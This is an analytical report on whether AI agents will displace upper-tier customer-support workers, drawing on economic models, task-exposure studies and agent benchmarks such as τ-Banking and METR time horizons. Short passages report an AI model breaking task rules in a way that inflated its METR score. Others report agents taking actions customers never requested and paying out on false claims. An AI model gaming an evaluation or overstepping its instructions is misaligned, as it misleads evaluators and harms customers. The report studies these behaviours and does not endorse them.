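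Xu and colleagues stress that the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises, so demand for experts can hold steady or even grow for a while. In this version, though, the number of experts falls from the start, at first more slowly than the number of workers. The number of experts can grow in the versions where AI assists workers or answers their questions in place of an expert, because companies then hire less knowledgeable workers, and experts have to help them or check their work more often.

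If AI does 90% of the tasks, about four-fifths of the workers' remaining time is spent checking and redoing its work. Most of those jobs depend on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the company checks every answer. Companies that run support agents don't have to do that. Alibaba, for instance, relies partly on its flagging algorithm. A company that checked only a sample would need far fewer workers, if it could tolerate the errors it missed.

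Specialists who check AI output also help to replace themselves, because their verdicts become the data that teach the AI to work without them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the "Codifier's Curse." For example, a disputes specialist who corrects an agent's findings is also producing training data for that agent.

Software development gives a more encouraging comparison. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated teams in which developers supervise AI agents and handle problems the agents can't resolve, and searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios. More capable agents needed less supervision, and with the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs. Even so, in most scenarios the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents. However, the simulation favors people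 because developers keep responsibility for the code and bugs that reach users are very expensive. A wrong answer about a delivery date costs much less, so support managers have less reason to pay for this much checking.

### Whether the hard cases run out

This leaves open how far z can rise. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the question for a whole economy. It divides all human work into small tasks and orders them by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

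If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, some always remain above the line. Wages can then rise forever, provided enough tasks remain at the difficult end and companies invest fast enough in machines to keep human labor scarce. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, this requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by less than 18% a year. If human tasks have an upper limit, the line eventually passes it and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work.

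Wages can also collapse well before machines can do everything. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by around 85%. By the time machines can do 91%, so few tasks are left that only people can do that workers compete with machines for ordinary ones. A worker whose pay had risen for years could therefore conclude that the remaining hard tasks were safe shortly before wages fell.

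In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end. With full automation within five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail remains, so wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year. Someone who lost a support job in the second year would wait about seven years for that recovery to begin.

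In support, the judgment view resembles the case without an upper limit, and the moving-line view resembles the case with one. Support looks like work with a limit, because a company has a finite number of products and procedures, and specialists settle most escalated cases in minutes or hours. Some disputes, like the one over the $700 payment, are hard because nobody has the facts, including the human specialist. But Korinek and Suh's result on wages concerns the whole economy. Support could run out of hard cases while other work does not, and displaced workers might then find decent pay elsewhere.

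Korinek and Suh also allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as judge or priest, that a society chooses to keep human although machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. This is the thin-layer view applied to a whole economy. In a single company, reserving work for people sets a minimum number of staff. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), the number of managers likewise falls toward a limit above zero if some decisions always need a person. In the illustrative department, a rule that reserved 2% of cases for people, at 30 minutes each, would guarantee eight jobs however good the agents became. Protecting all 77 jobs would require reserving 20% of cases.

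### Whether cheaper service brings in enough new cases

The remaining way to keep the upper tier busy is to increase the volume of work. Garicano's condition for this is that turning a messy need into a task AI can attempt must cost less than the value AI produces on it. That cost includes specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the result. If the condition holds, companies keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again, and people can still earn a wage by saving some of that computing power or solving what the AI can't. If it doesn't, the supply of work stalls and AI does the work there is.

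The condition is plausible for things companies sell. An entrepreneur who can produce legal advice or tutoring cheaply has good reason to look for more customers. But most companies don't sell support, so each case is a cost to them. If AI agents make support cheap, a company may answer more questions, but it will also use them to find out why customers are asking and fix the cause.

Some growth is still likely, both from questions that customers now drop and from other sources. Customers may let their own AI agents write to companies, which would make disputing a fee almost effortless. A bank could also start offering help it never had the staff for, such as reviewing a customer's budget every month.

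The increase would have to be very large, however. If 1% of cases are escalated and each takes an hour, the illustrative department needs ten times its present volume to keep 77 people in the upper tier, and thirty times to employ all 231 of its original workers. Volume that grows by 10% a year takes 24 years to rise tenfold, and the escalation rate could fall further in that time. Service may not become nearly free, either. Gartner forecasts that each case resolved by AI will cost more than $3 in 2030, which would give companies a reason to discourage trivial questions.

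New cases are also likely to be easier than existing ones. Someone whose card is stolen already calls the bank, however long the wait. People who start calling because calling has become quick mostly have smaller problems, which the agents can handle. If the extra cases escalated at half the rate of the existing ones, the department would need nineteen times its present volume to keep its 77 specialists.

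## What task-exposure studies say about judgment-heavy work

The models in the previous section all depend on how much of the specialists' work AI can do, but none of them measures it. Exposure studies estimate it for hundreds of occupations. Exposure means how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, so a high score doesn't mean the jobs will disappear. If the judgment view is right, scores should drop as the work gets harder, and a worker who moves from tier 1 to an upper tier should end up in a less exposed job.

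### How researchers score an occupation

Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks. People or AI models rate each task, and the researchers average the ratings for each occupation.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern for language models. They asked whether access to a model would let a person finish a task in half the time without loss of quality, and sorted the tasks into three groups:

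- E0, no exposure: the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but a program built around it could.

In a bank's support department, drafting a reply to a customer would probably be E1. Freezing a card would be E2, because the model needs a connection to the bank's systems.

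"GPTs are GPTs" combines its task ratings in three ways. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks equally, and beta, the main measure, gives E2 tasks half weight. An occupation with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and four E0 tasks of equal importance has an alpha of 20%, a beta of 40% and a zeta of 60%. By the beta measure, 19% of US workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed.

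The study found that better-paid occupations tended to have higher exposure scores, contrary to the expectation that automation starts with low-paid work. O\*NET groups occupations by how much preparation they need. The share of workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed was 0% in the group needing the least preparation, 11% in the middle group, 35% in the next and 26% in the group needing the most. So moving up to better-paid work does not necessarily reduce a worker's exposure to AI.

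One result does favor the judgment view. Occupations that rely on critical thinking scored lower on exposure, while those that rely on writing or programming scored higher. However, the raters often had trouble with tasks such as making decisions and counseling, where regulation or custom calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy. They had to choose between rating what a model could do and rating what people would let it do. A low rating for a judgment task in 2023 may therefore reflect custom, which would support the thin-layer view more than the judgment view.

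### Measuring what people use AI for

Newer studies use records of what people do with AI. In 2026, Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as something a language model could speed up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that users hand over completely count in full, and tasks they do with Claude count half. The researchers weight each task by the time workers spend on it.

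By this measure, customer service representatives are the second most exposed occupation in the United States. The Decoder gives their score as 70.1%, behind computer programmers at 74.5%. Anthropic increasingly sees the representatives' main tasks in automated requests to Claude, so the score partly reflects support agents that companies already run. Most other work is much further from its theoretical limit. Claude covered 33% of tasks across computer and mathematical jobs, compared with a possible 94% under the 2023 ratings.

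In June, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. Respondents estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Those with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often described work that needs judgment and awareness of context.

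This is what the judgment view predicts, but the survey also supports the moving-line view. Experienced and inexperienced workers expected AI's share of their tasks to rise by about the same amount over the next year. If they are right, AI's share of experienced workers' tasks is lower but will grow about as fast. The respondents were frequent Claude users, and about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs. People may also overrate how much judgment their own work requires.

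*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, analyzed 200,000 US conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. The study used a language model to identify which of O\*NET's 332 broader work activities appeared in each conversation, separately for what the user wanted and what the chatbot did. An activity counts toward an occupation's "AI applicability score" only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution depends on how often the chatbot completed it, how much of it the chatbot could handle and how important it is to the occupation. For example, if Copilot finishes an activity in 80% of conversations and shows at least moderate ability in half of them, the activity contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% of its weight.

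This method may overstate AI's ability to do support work. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the chatbot plays "a service role" in which, whatever the user wants, it explains, assists and responds. Almost any chat therefore resembles a support conversation, even if the AI couldn't access an account or freeze a card.

*Generative AI and jobs*, the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, relies on a survey of 1,640 workers in Poland about how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks. Researchers then compared the answers with the views of international experts over several rounds of discussion. Párraga Pérez (2025), summarizing the results on an EU website, reports that about 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. Clerical jobs are among the most exposed. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* says jobs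 are most likely to be transformed, not replaced, but task ratings cannot show which option employers will choose.

### Whether the upper tiers score lower

In the US data, customer service representatives are the closest match for tier 1, and technical support specialists and the representatives' first-line supervisors roughly match the upper tiers. Most published scores cover groups of occupations, which the table gives in brackets.

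| Measure | Customer service representatives | Their supervisors | Technical support specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and colleagues, use in 2024 | 0.33 (information and record clerks) | 0.25 (office supervisors) | 0.29 (all computer occupations) |
| Counts and colleagues, use in 2026 | 0.55 (all administrative support) | 0.55 (same group) | 0.64 (all computer and mathematical jobs) |
| Anthropic, theoretical exposure | 90% (all office jobs) | 90% (same group) | 94% (all computer and mathematical jobs) |

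In the 2024 data, the upper tiers score only somewhat lower on exposure. Information and record clerks ranked third of 95 occupational groups, computer occupations twelfth and office supervisors about twentieth. A representative who became a supervisor would have moved to a job that was about a quarter less exposed but still more exposed than roughly three-quarters of the groups. *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, an unofficial prototype of a career guide for New York, similarly puts supervisors in the second most exposed fifth of the state's jobs.

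Jobs better known for judgment scored much lower in 2024. Lawyers and judges scored 0.17, doctors and others who diagnose or treat patients 0.13, and top executives 0.11. Some of that work happens face to face, and people may not have brought such work to a free chatbot in 2024. Still, if the upper tiers of support resembled a judge's work more than a clerk's, the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 would probably have been bigger.

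More recent figures are less reassuring about the upper tiers. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. Its score of 0.55 for administrative support covers both representatives and supervisors, so it can't show a difference between them. Computer and mathematical jobs, which include technical support, had the highest score of all. Programmers are also in that group and may account for much of its score, but Anthropic's measure flags computer user support specialists separately, according to TechInformed.

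Counts and colleagues also found that making decisions and solving problems was one of the most common things users wanted help with. That and getting information together accounted for more than a quarter of users' goals, but only about 6% of the work done in the US labor market. People evidently use AI for work that takes judgment, but the logs show only that they asked for help, and the assistant mostly gave advice and explanations. For example, a manager who asks Copilot which of two suppliers to choose still makes the choice.

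Copilot use was more uneven in banks. Activities that never appeared in the Copilot data, such as negotiating contracts, made up an estimated 37% of the work in banking. Evaluating the quality or accuracy of data, which insurance claims adjusters and underwriters often do, appeared far less often than its share of the work would suggest. Counts and colleagues think such workers may need more specialized AI tools, so the low use is weak evidence about whether AI could do a disputes specialist's job.

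### Tiers that the occupation codes can't show

O\*NET does not record support tiers. It used to list customer service supervisors separately but has since merged them with other office supervisors, according to O\*NET's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*. The score of 0.25 therefore covers accounts payable supervisors and office managers as well as the person who approves a goodwill refund. Supervisors also spend much of their time directing staff, so even a precise score for them would be weak evidence about resolving hard cases.

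Disputes specialists are even harder to identify in task-exposure studies. Depending on the bank, a statistician might class one as a customer service representative, the same occupation as the tier-1 worker who escalated the case, and the two would then have identical exposure scores.

The ratings also don't account for how hard each case is. "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" is a single activity in O\*NET, whether the problem is a lost card or an unexplained $700 payment, but companies divide such activities between tiers mostly by difficulty. Eloundou and colleagues noticed a similar problem when their raters judged activities without knowing which occupations they belonged to. One activity, carrying out financial transactions, covered both a casino worker cashing checks and an online merchant sending a confirmation email.

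The small difference between tiers in the Microsoft data is weak evidence for either the judgment view or the moving-line view. It may understate the difference between easy and hard cases, because both count toward the same score.

### Why it matters which tasks AI takes

An exposure score measures how much of a job AI could affect, but pay depends heavily on which part. Autor and Thompson illustrated this with two occupations in a 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* School crossing guards earn a median of $36,370 a year and air traffic controllers $137,380. Both prevent traffic collisions, but far fewer people can do the controller's job.

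*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the research behind the authors' comparison of accounting and inventory clerks, treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same worker has to do. The expert tasks limit who qualifies. MIT (2026) lecture slides apply this to an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks to automation. If it loses expert tasks, pay falls and the number of jobs grows, as happened with inventory clerks. If it loses simple tasks, pay rises and the number of jobs shrinks, as happened with accounting clerks. The exposure score would be 25% in both cases. According to a summary on MIT's website, these effects were distinct in the historical data from the effect of how many tasks an occupation gained or lost.

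Which of the two happens in a support team depends on the kind of AI the company buys. Suppose a tier-1 worker at the bank splits the day equally among replacing cards, finding the right procedure, calming upset customers and taking down disputes.

If an AI agent handles a bank's card replacements, it removes the simplest quarter of the service worker's job. The bank then needs fewer workers, but each has to be better with upset customers and unclear disputes, so their pay should rise. Pay should fall if an AI assistant instead finds the right procedure for workers, because the job becomes easier to learn when they no longer need much of the knowledge that comes with experience.

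AI affects a quarter of the work in both cases, but only the agent moves workers up in the way managers promise, and it does so for fewer of them. A company could also use both, with the agent taking the easy cases and the assistant making the rest easier. The effect on pay would then be hard to predict.

The same reasoning applies one tier higher. The disputes specialist's job requires more expertise if AI gathers the transaction records, but less if AI drafts the finding and the specialist only approves it, even if the specialist keeps the title and the final say.

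Inventory clerks gained jobs when their work became easier, but support workers may not. A department with a limited number of cases has no obvious reason to hire more people, so its workers' pay could fall without the number of jobs growing.

An early test by the investment firm Apollo points toward a bad outcome for low-paid workers. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and classed those with observed exposure of at least 50% as highly exposed. That group would include customer service representatives, at 70%. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7%, but the researchers found no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while the highest earners saw no significant change.

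If AI had mainly taken over simple tasks, Autor and Thompson's model would predict rising pay in these jobs. Slower wage growth at the bottom suggests AI may instead be replacing some of the knowledge that experienced workers were paid for. But Edlich and Slok didn't measure which tasks the occupations lost, and employers may have held back raises in these jobs after 2023 for other reasons.

### What a task average leaves out

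Many of the ratings are old. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combine five earlier measures, including those of Eloundou, Tomlinson and Anthropic's researchers. For the three theoretical measures, raters assumed AI no better than that available in mid-2023. A task that 2023's models couldn't speed up still counts as unexposed in those three, even if an agent now does it every day.

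Anthropic's observed measure has the same limitation, because it excludes any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated E0. The effect is small so far, since these tasks make up only 3% of Claude use. It would grow if agents began doing work that was considered beyond them in 2023, which could happen with hard support cases.

Scores can also rise because people find new uses for AI, even if the AI hasn't improved. In the nine months of 2024 that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, scores rose mainly because users brought Copilot a wider variety of tasks. The share of each activity that Copilot could handle stayed roughly flat.

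A bigger gap in exposure studies is that they don't measure how reliably an agent works alone. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a person with AI could finish a task in half the time at the same quality. That person can correct mistakes that an agent working alone may miss. Suppose a disputed payment takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole case right only 82% of the time, although an exposure study might rate all ten steps as exposed. Benchmarks that give agents whole cases are a better guide to reliability.

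Using data from November 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) found that Claude sped up tasks requiring a college education twelvefold and tasks at high-school level ninefold, but completed the college-level tasks successfully only 66% of the time. The speedup is a reason for a company to use AI on its hardest work first, but the failure rate is a reason to have a specialist check every case. Newer models have since come out, so the failure rate is probably lower now.

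The averages also count a decision as one task among many. Suppose a disputes specialist spends 27 minutes on a case reading records and writing letters, and three minutes deciding whether the customer authorized the payment. A time-weighted exposure score would be 90% if AI could speed up everything except the decision, but 10% if AI could make only the decision, even though the bank would then have little reason to employ an expert.

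Keeping judgment with people does not protect many jobs when reading and writing take up 90% of the work. If AI halves the time spent on reading and writing, a 30-minute case takes 16.5 minutes. If AI does all of it, only three minutes remain, and one specialist can decide as many cases as ten did before. A person still makes every decision, consistent with the judgment view, but the bank no longer needs nine of the ten specialists unless it finds more disputes or has them examine each one for longer.

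In practice, a decision may be hard to separate from the rest of the case. A specialist often forms a view while reading the records, and might need almost as long to reach one from an AI summary. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses the "connecting glue" between tasks. Anthropic's researchers cite a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's tasks depend on one another so closely that AI may affect employment only once it has reached all of them. If disputes work like that, there could be almost no job losses at a score of 90% and a great many as the score rises to 100%.

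The Bureau's projections also show how loosely exposure and employment are related. It put 206 of 831 occupations in its "very high" exposure category, including customer service representatives and web developers. According to TechInformed, the Bureau expects employment of representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%. Massenkoff and McCrory found only a slight relationship between their measure and the Bureau's previous projections. An occupation with ten points more exposure had projected growth 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no relationship.

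Exposure also doesn't measure cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, but can do only 0.3% of all job tasks at a competitive price. Software is much cheaper than robots, so the gap between what is possible and what is affordable is likely to be smaller for support work.

The same study found that robots or language models could do or speed up about 80% of US job tasks, measured by working time. The remaining work was either highly interpersonal or needed physical skills that robots lack. Investigating a disputed payment doesn't fit either description very well. Calming the customer afterwards is closer to interpersonal work, and tier-1 workers may already be better at that than the specialists above them.

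## How well AI agents handle long and complicated support cases

Exposure scores rate each task separately, but a single wrong step can make a whole support case fail. To test whole cases, researchers build simulated support departments and count how often an agent leaves the customer's records exactly as they should be. In the simulations closest to tier 1, the best agents now succeed in more than four out of five cases. In the one closest to the upper tiers, a simulated bank, the best success rate rose from a quarter in March 2026 to about half in December.

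### How τ-bench works

Most of these figures come from τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its later versions. Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, introduced the test in 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal and a few personal details, such as a traveler who wants to change a flight. The agent has a manual of company rules and tools for looking up a booking, changing it or issuing a refund. It can't see the customer's script, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

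When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it would be in if the case had been handled correctly. An agent fails if it refunds the wrong amount, even if it was friendly, or if it does everything right but also makes a change nobody asked for. Grading this way takes little effort and is consistent, but the test can only include cases with one correct outcome.

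The first versions covered a shop and an airline. In a telecom version released in 2025, the customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone setting while the agent gives instructions. In an update on Sierra's website, Shi and colleagues write that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in all three domains on the first try.

Some of the failures in older results on the airline version came from errors in the test. An earlier audit found problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26, and accuracy rose markedly.

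In all three settings, the agent gets the rules at the start and has to apply them, much as Taobao's workers follow decision trees. A score above 80% suggests that agents can do most of this part of tier 1's work, at least with simulated customers.

### Cases that span many documents

τ-Banking, the simulated bank with the lost-wallet conversation, is a later addition to the same family. It's the public test closest to upper-tier work, because the agent has to find the rules before it can apply them. The bank has 698 documents on topics from savings rates to the procedure for blocking a customer, and a task draws on 18.6 of them on average.

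An agent starts with 14 tools and can learn of another 51 only from the documents that mention them. If it never finds the document on closing an account, it cannot close one. The average task takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33.

Shi and colleagues looked at why agents failed in this setting:

- In about 23% of failed attempts, the agent searched badly or made an assumption when it should have asked. One customer wants to know which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume this means credit cards.
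- In about 14.5%, it lost track of how products interact. Agents trying to get a customer the best savings rate chose an account with an advertised bonus over one with a higher basic rate.
- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order. One customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents simply followed the order in which the customer had made the requests.
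- In about 4%, it believed the customer too readily. After the system had shown that a dispute was still under review, the customer claimed that the bank had approved it and asked for the money. Many agents paid.

A new employee on a disputes desk might make these mistakes, and a bank would care a lot about the last one. But all 97 tasks have a right answer, and two reviewers confirmed that the documents lead to it. The specialist with the $700 payment has to decide whether a customer is telling the truth, which no document can settle. τ-Banking tests whether an agent can overcome missing knowledge, the first obstacle that sends cases upward, and is much weaker evidence about judgment.

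### From a quarter to a half in nine months

| When (2026) | Best model | How the agent got its documents | Passed on one try | Passed on all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.2 | Searched the files with typed commands | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.5 | Received the right ones at the start | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Later update | GPT-5.5 | Chose among three search methods | 37.4% | 20.6% |
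| December | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis' own setup | 51.3% | – |

The December score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 is second with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 is third with 50.5%. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so the difference between first and third place is less than one task. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, is among the top three. If nobody has tested these two, the best agent a bank could build may do somewhat better than 51%.

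The setups differ, so the rows don't form a clean trend. In March, changing only the search method shifted some models' pass rates by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, passed 17.8% of tasks with a keyword search and 24.7% when it could explore the files with typed commands. But the rise since March is about 26 points, more than any change of search method produced in the original tests, so most of it probably reflects better models.

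Shi and colleagues report that weak agents search once at the start and work from whatever they find, while GPT-5.5 searches again when the conversation changes direction. When a customer became frustrated, it looked up the bank's procedure for escalating. Even so, it needed only 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Many other models still do more than the customer wanted, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

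If people had to take every case the agent failed, their share of these cases would have fallen by a third in nine months, from about 75% to 49%. If failures kept falling at that rate, they would reach 10% in the autumn of 2029. This is at best a rough guide, because it extrapolates from two scores with different setups, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will keep handling cases of this kind for decades.

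Agents also get individual steps wrong less often than the low scores suggest, because small error rates compound over a case. If an agent's mistakes were independent, a score of 51.3% over 9.5 tool calls would mean it got about 93% of the calls right. To pass 95% of cases, it would need to get about 99.5% of them right.

### What simulated customers leave out

A simulated customer could spoil the test by getting its own details wrong. Shi and colleagues had two annotators with customer service expertise check 194 conversations, and found only four in which the customer made a mistake that could have made a correct agent fail. So the simulated customers follow their scripts well, but they may not behave like real customers, who have no script.

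Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't vary in expertise as real ones do, and don't use local expressions or broken grammar. This probably makes the scores too high. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded a task's instructions without changing their meaning, many models did worse, some of them much worse. The same models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. A real bank's customers describe the same problem in many different ways, which may cause an agent more trouble than a system outage.

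Some simulated customers make false claims, but a script sets those claims in advance. A real fraudster will change the story until it works. Rabanser and colleagues also leave deliberate attacks out of their study, so neither project shows how agents would do against the people disputes staff worry about most.

Real customers can also make things easier for an agent. They may correct a wrong address or call back the next day, and the company can fix some mistakes before they do harm. The benchmark counts any wrong final state as a failure, however small the error.

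There is also no comparison with human workers. The reviewers worked through every task by hand with the right documents in front of them, which shows that the tasks are solvable but not how many an ordinary specialist would get right during a busy shift. An agent that passes 51% of the tasks is not ready to work alone at a bank, but it is unclear whether it would do worse than a tier-1 worker in their second week.

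### The same case four times

The last column of the table shows pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all k separate attempts. This matters because a bank wants a hundred customers with the same problem to get the same answer, and one success shows little about the other ninety-nine.

If an agent passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

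pass^k = p^k

GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on one try. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success on each try, it would pass all four tries only about 2% of the time (0.374⁴). It actually did so 20.6% of the time, about ten times as often. It must therefore pass certain tasks repeatedly while it keeps failing others.

The two figures don't show exactly how the successes cluster. Two rather different patterns fit them:

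- The agent always passes about 20% of the tasks and has roughly a one-in-five chance on each of the others.
- The agent passes about 46% of the tasks with a probability of 82% each, and never passes the rest.

If the first pattern is right, a bank could give the agent a fifth of its cases without checking the results. If the second is right, it could give the agent nearly half, but a person would have to find the 18% that go wrong. The actual pattern may be somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar result in another field. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on technical tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

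This pattern is easier for managers to handle than random failure would be, because they could sort cases by type, measure how the agent does on each type, and send people only the types it fails at. But sorting is harder in a bank than in a benchmark, because a customer calls once, whereas researchers can run the same task four times, and two cases that look alike may differ in a detail that the agent gets wrong.

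Part of the inconsistency seems to come from searching for documents. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the right documents at the start, its rate of passing all four tries was about two-thirds of its rate of passing a single try. For GPT-5.2, which had to find the documents itself, the ratio was a little over a third. This evidence is only suggestive because the models differ. Still, a company can improve its documents without waiting for a better model, as Fin did for its billing questions.

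Consistency in general has improved more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often did so in only some of the runs. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. One possible reason is that a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

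### Whether agents know when to hand over

An agent that fails half of its cases can still be useful if it can identify those cases and pass them on, since the upper tiers would then get only the cases that need them. Otherwise, a person has to check every case, or some of its mistakes will reach customers.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking agents after each task how confident they were. They measured two things that sound similar but matter in different ways.

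Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so an agent that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers compare every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 cases right and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to escalate. If a company escalated 30 cases at random, it would catch about nine of the agent's 30 mistakes, and the other 21 or so would reach customers. If the agent's confidence were always lower on the cases it got wrong, escalating the 30 cases with the lowest confidence would catch every mistake.

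Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks. It hasn't noticeably improved on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Agents also became somewhat worse at judging themselves as GAIA's tasks got harder, although this varied a lot between models.

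Agents seem to be getting better at recognizing their failures in structured support work, where the rules are clear, but not in open-ended work. This is a problem for the upper tiers, where cases are more open-ended. The evidence on support is also thin, since it comes from 26 tasks. And the researchers asked agents how confident they were after they had finished, but an agent about to refund the wrong person needs to have doubts before it acts.

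The mistakes are becoming less serious. The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. A company using such an agent needs people to check its work even if it needs few people to resolve cases, so poor discrimination protects checking jobs more than resolving jobs.

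### How long a task agents can finish

Forecasters who expect AI to take over the upper tiers often point to a different measure. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of technical tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the usual form of this curve, if p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time,

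log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

where a reflects how capable the agent is and b how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a success rate of one half the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log t = a / b.

The horizon has grown very fast:

- GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.
- Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours and 49 minutes a few months later, according to METR (2026).
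- Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts.
- GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information.

Faisal estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one work week.

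The exact values are much less certain than the growth. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. Few of the tasks were very long, and for many of those METR had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had already enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026). In November, an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. These should improve the estimates at the top of the range, though human times are hardest to get for such tasks.

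When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's long-task score depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model broke the rules of the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a score of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. It is therefore fairly safe to say that agents can do much longer technical tasks than they could a year ago, but not that any particular model can do a week's work.

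Even a precise time horizon would be a poor guide to whether an agent can handle a support case. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Most support cases fall within that range. A worker on Taobao spends about four minutes on a chat, and a difficult dispute might take half an hour.

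Claude Opus 4.5 could do half of the software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, but it passed only 40% of the banking tasks, even when given the right documents. Those documents average about 4,000 words per task, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Banking cases are hard because rules interact, customers leave things out, and one wrong entry makes the result wrong.

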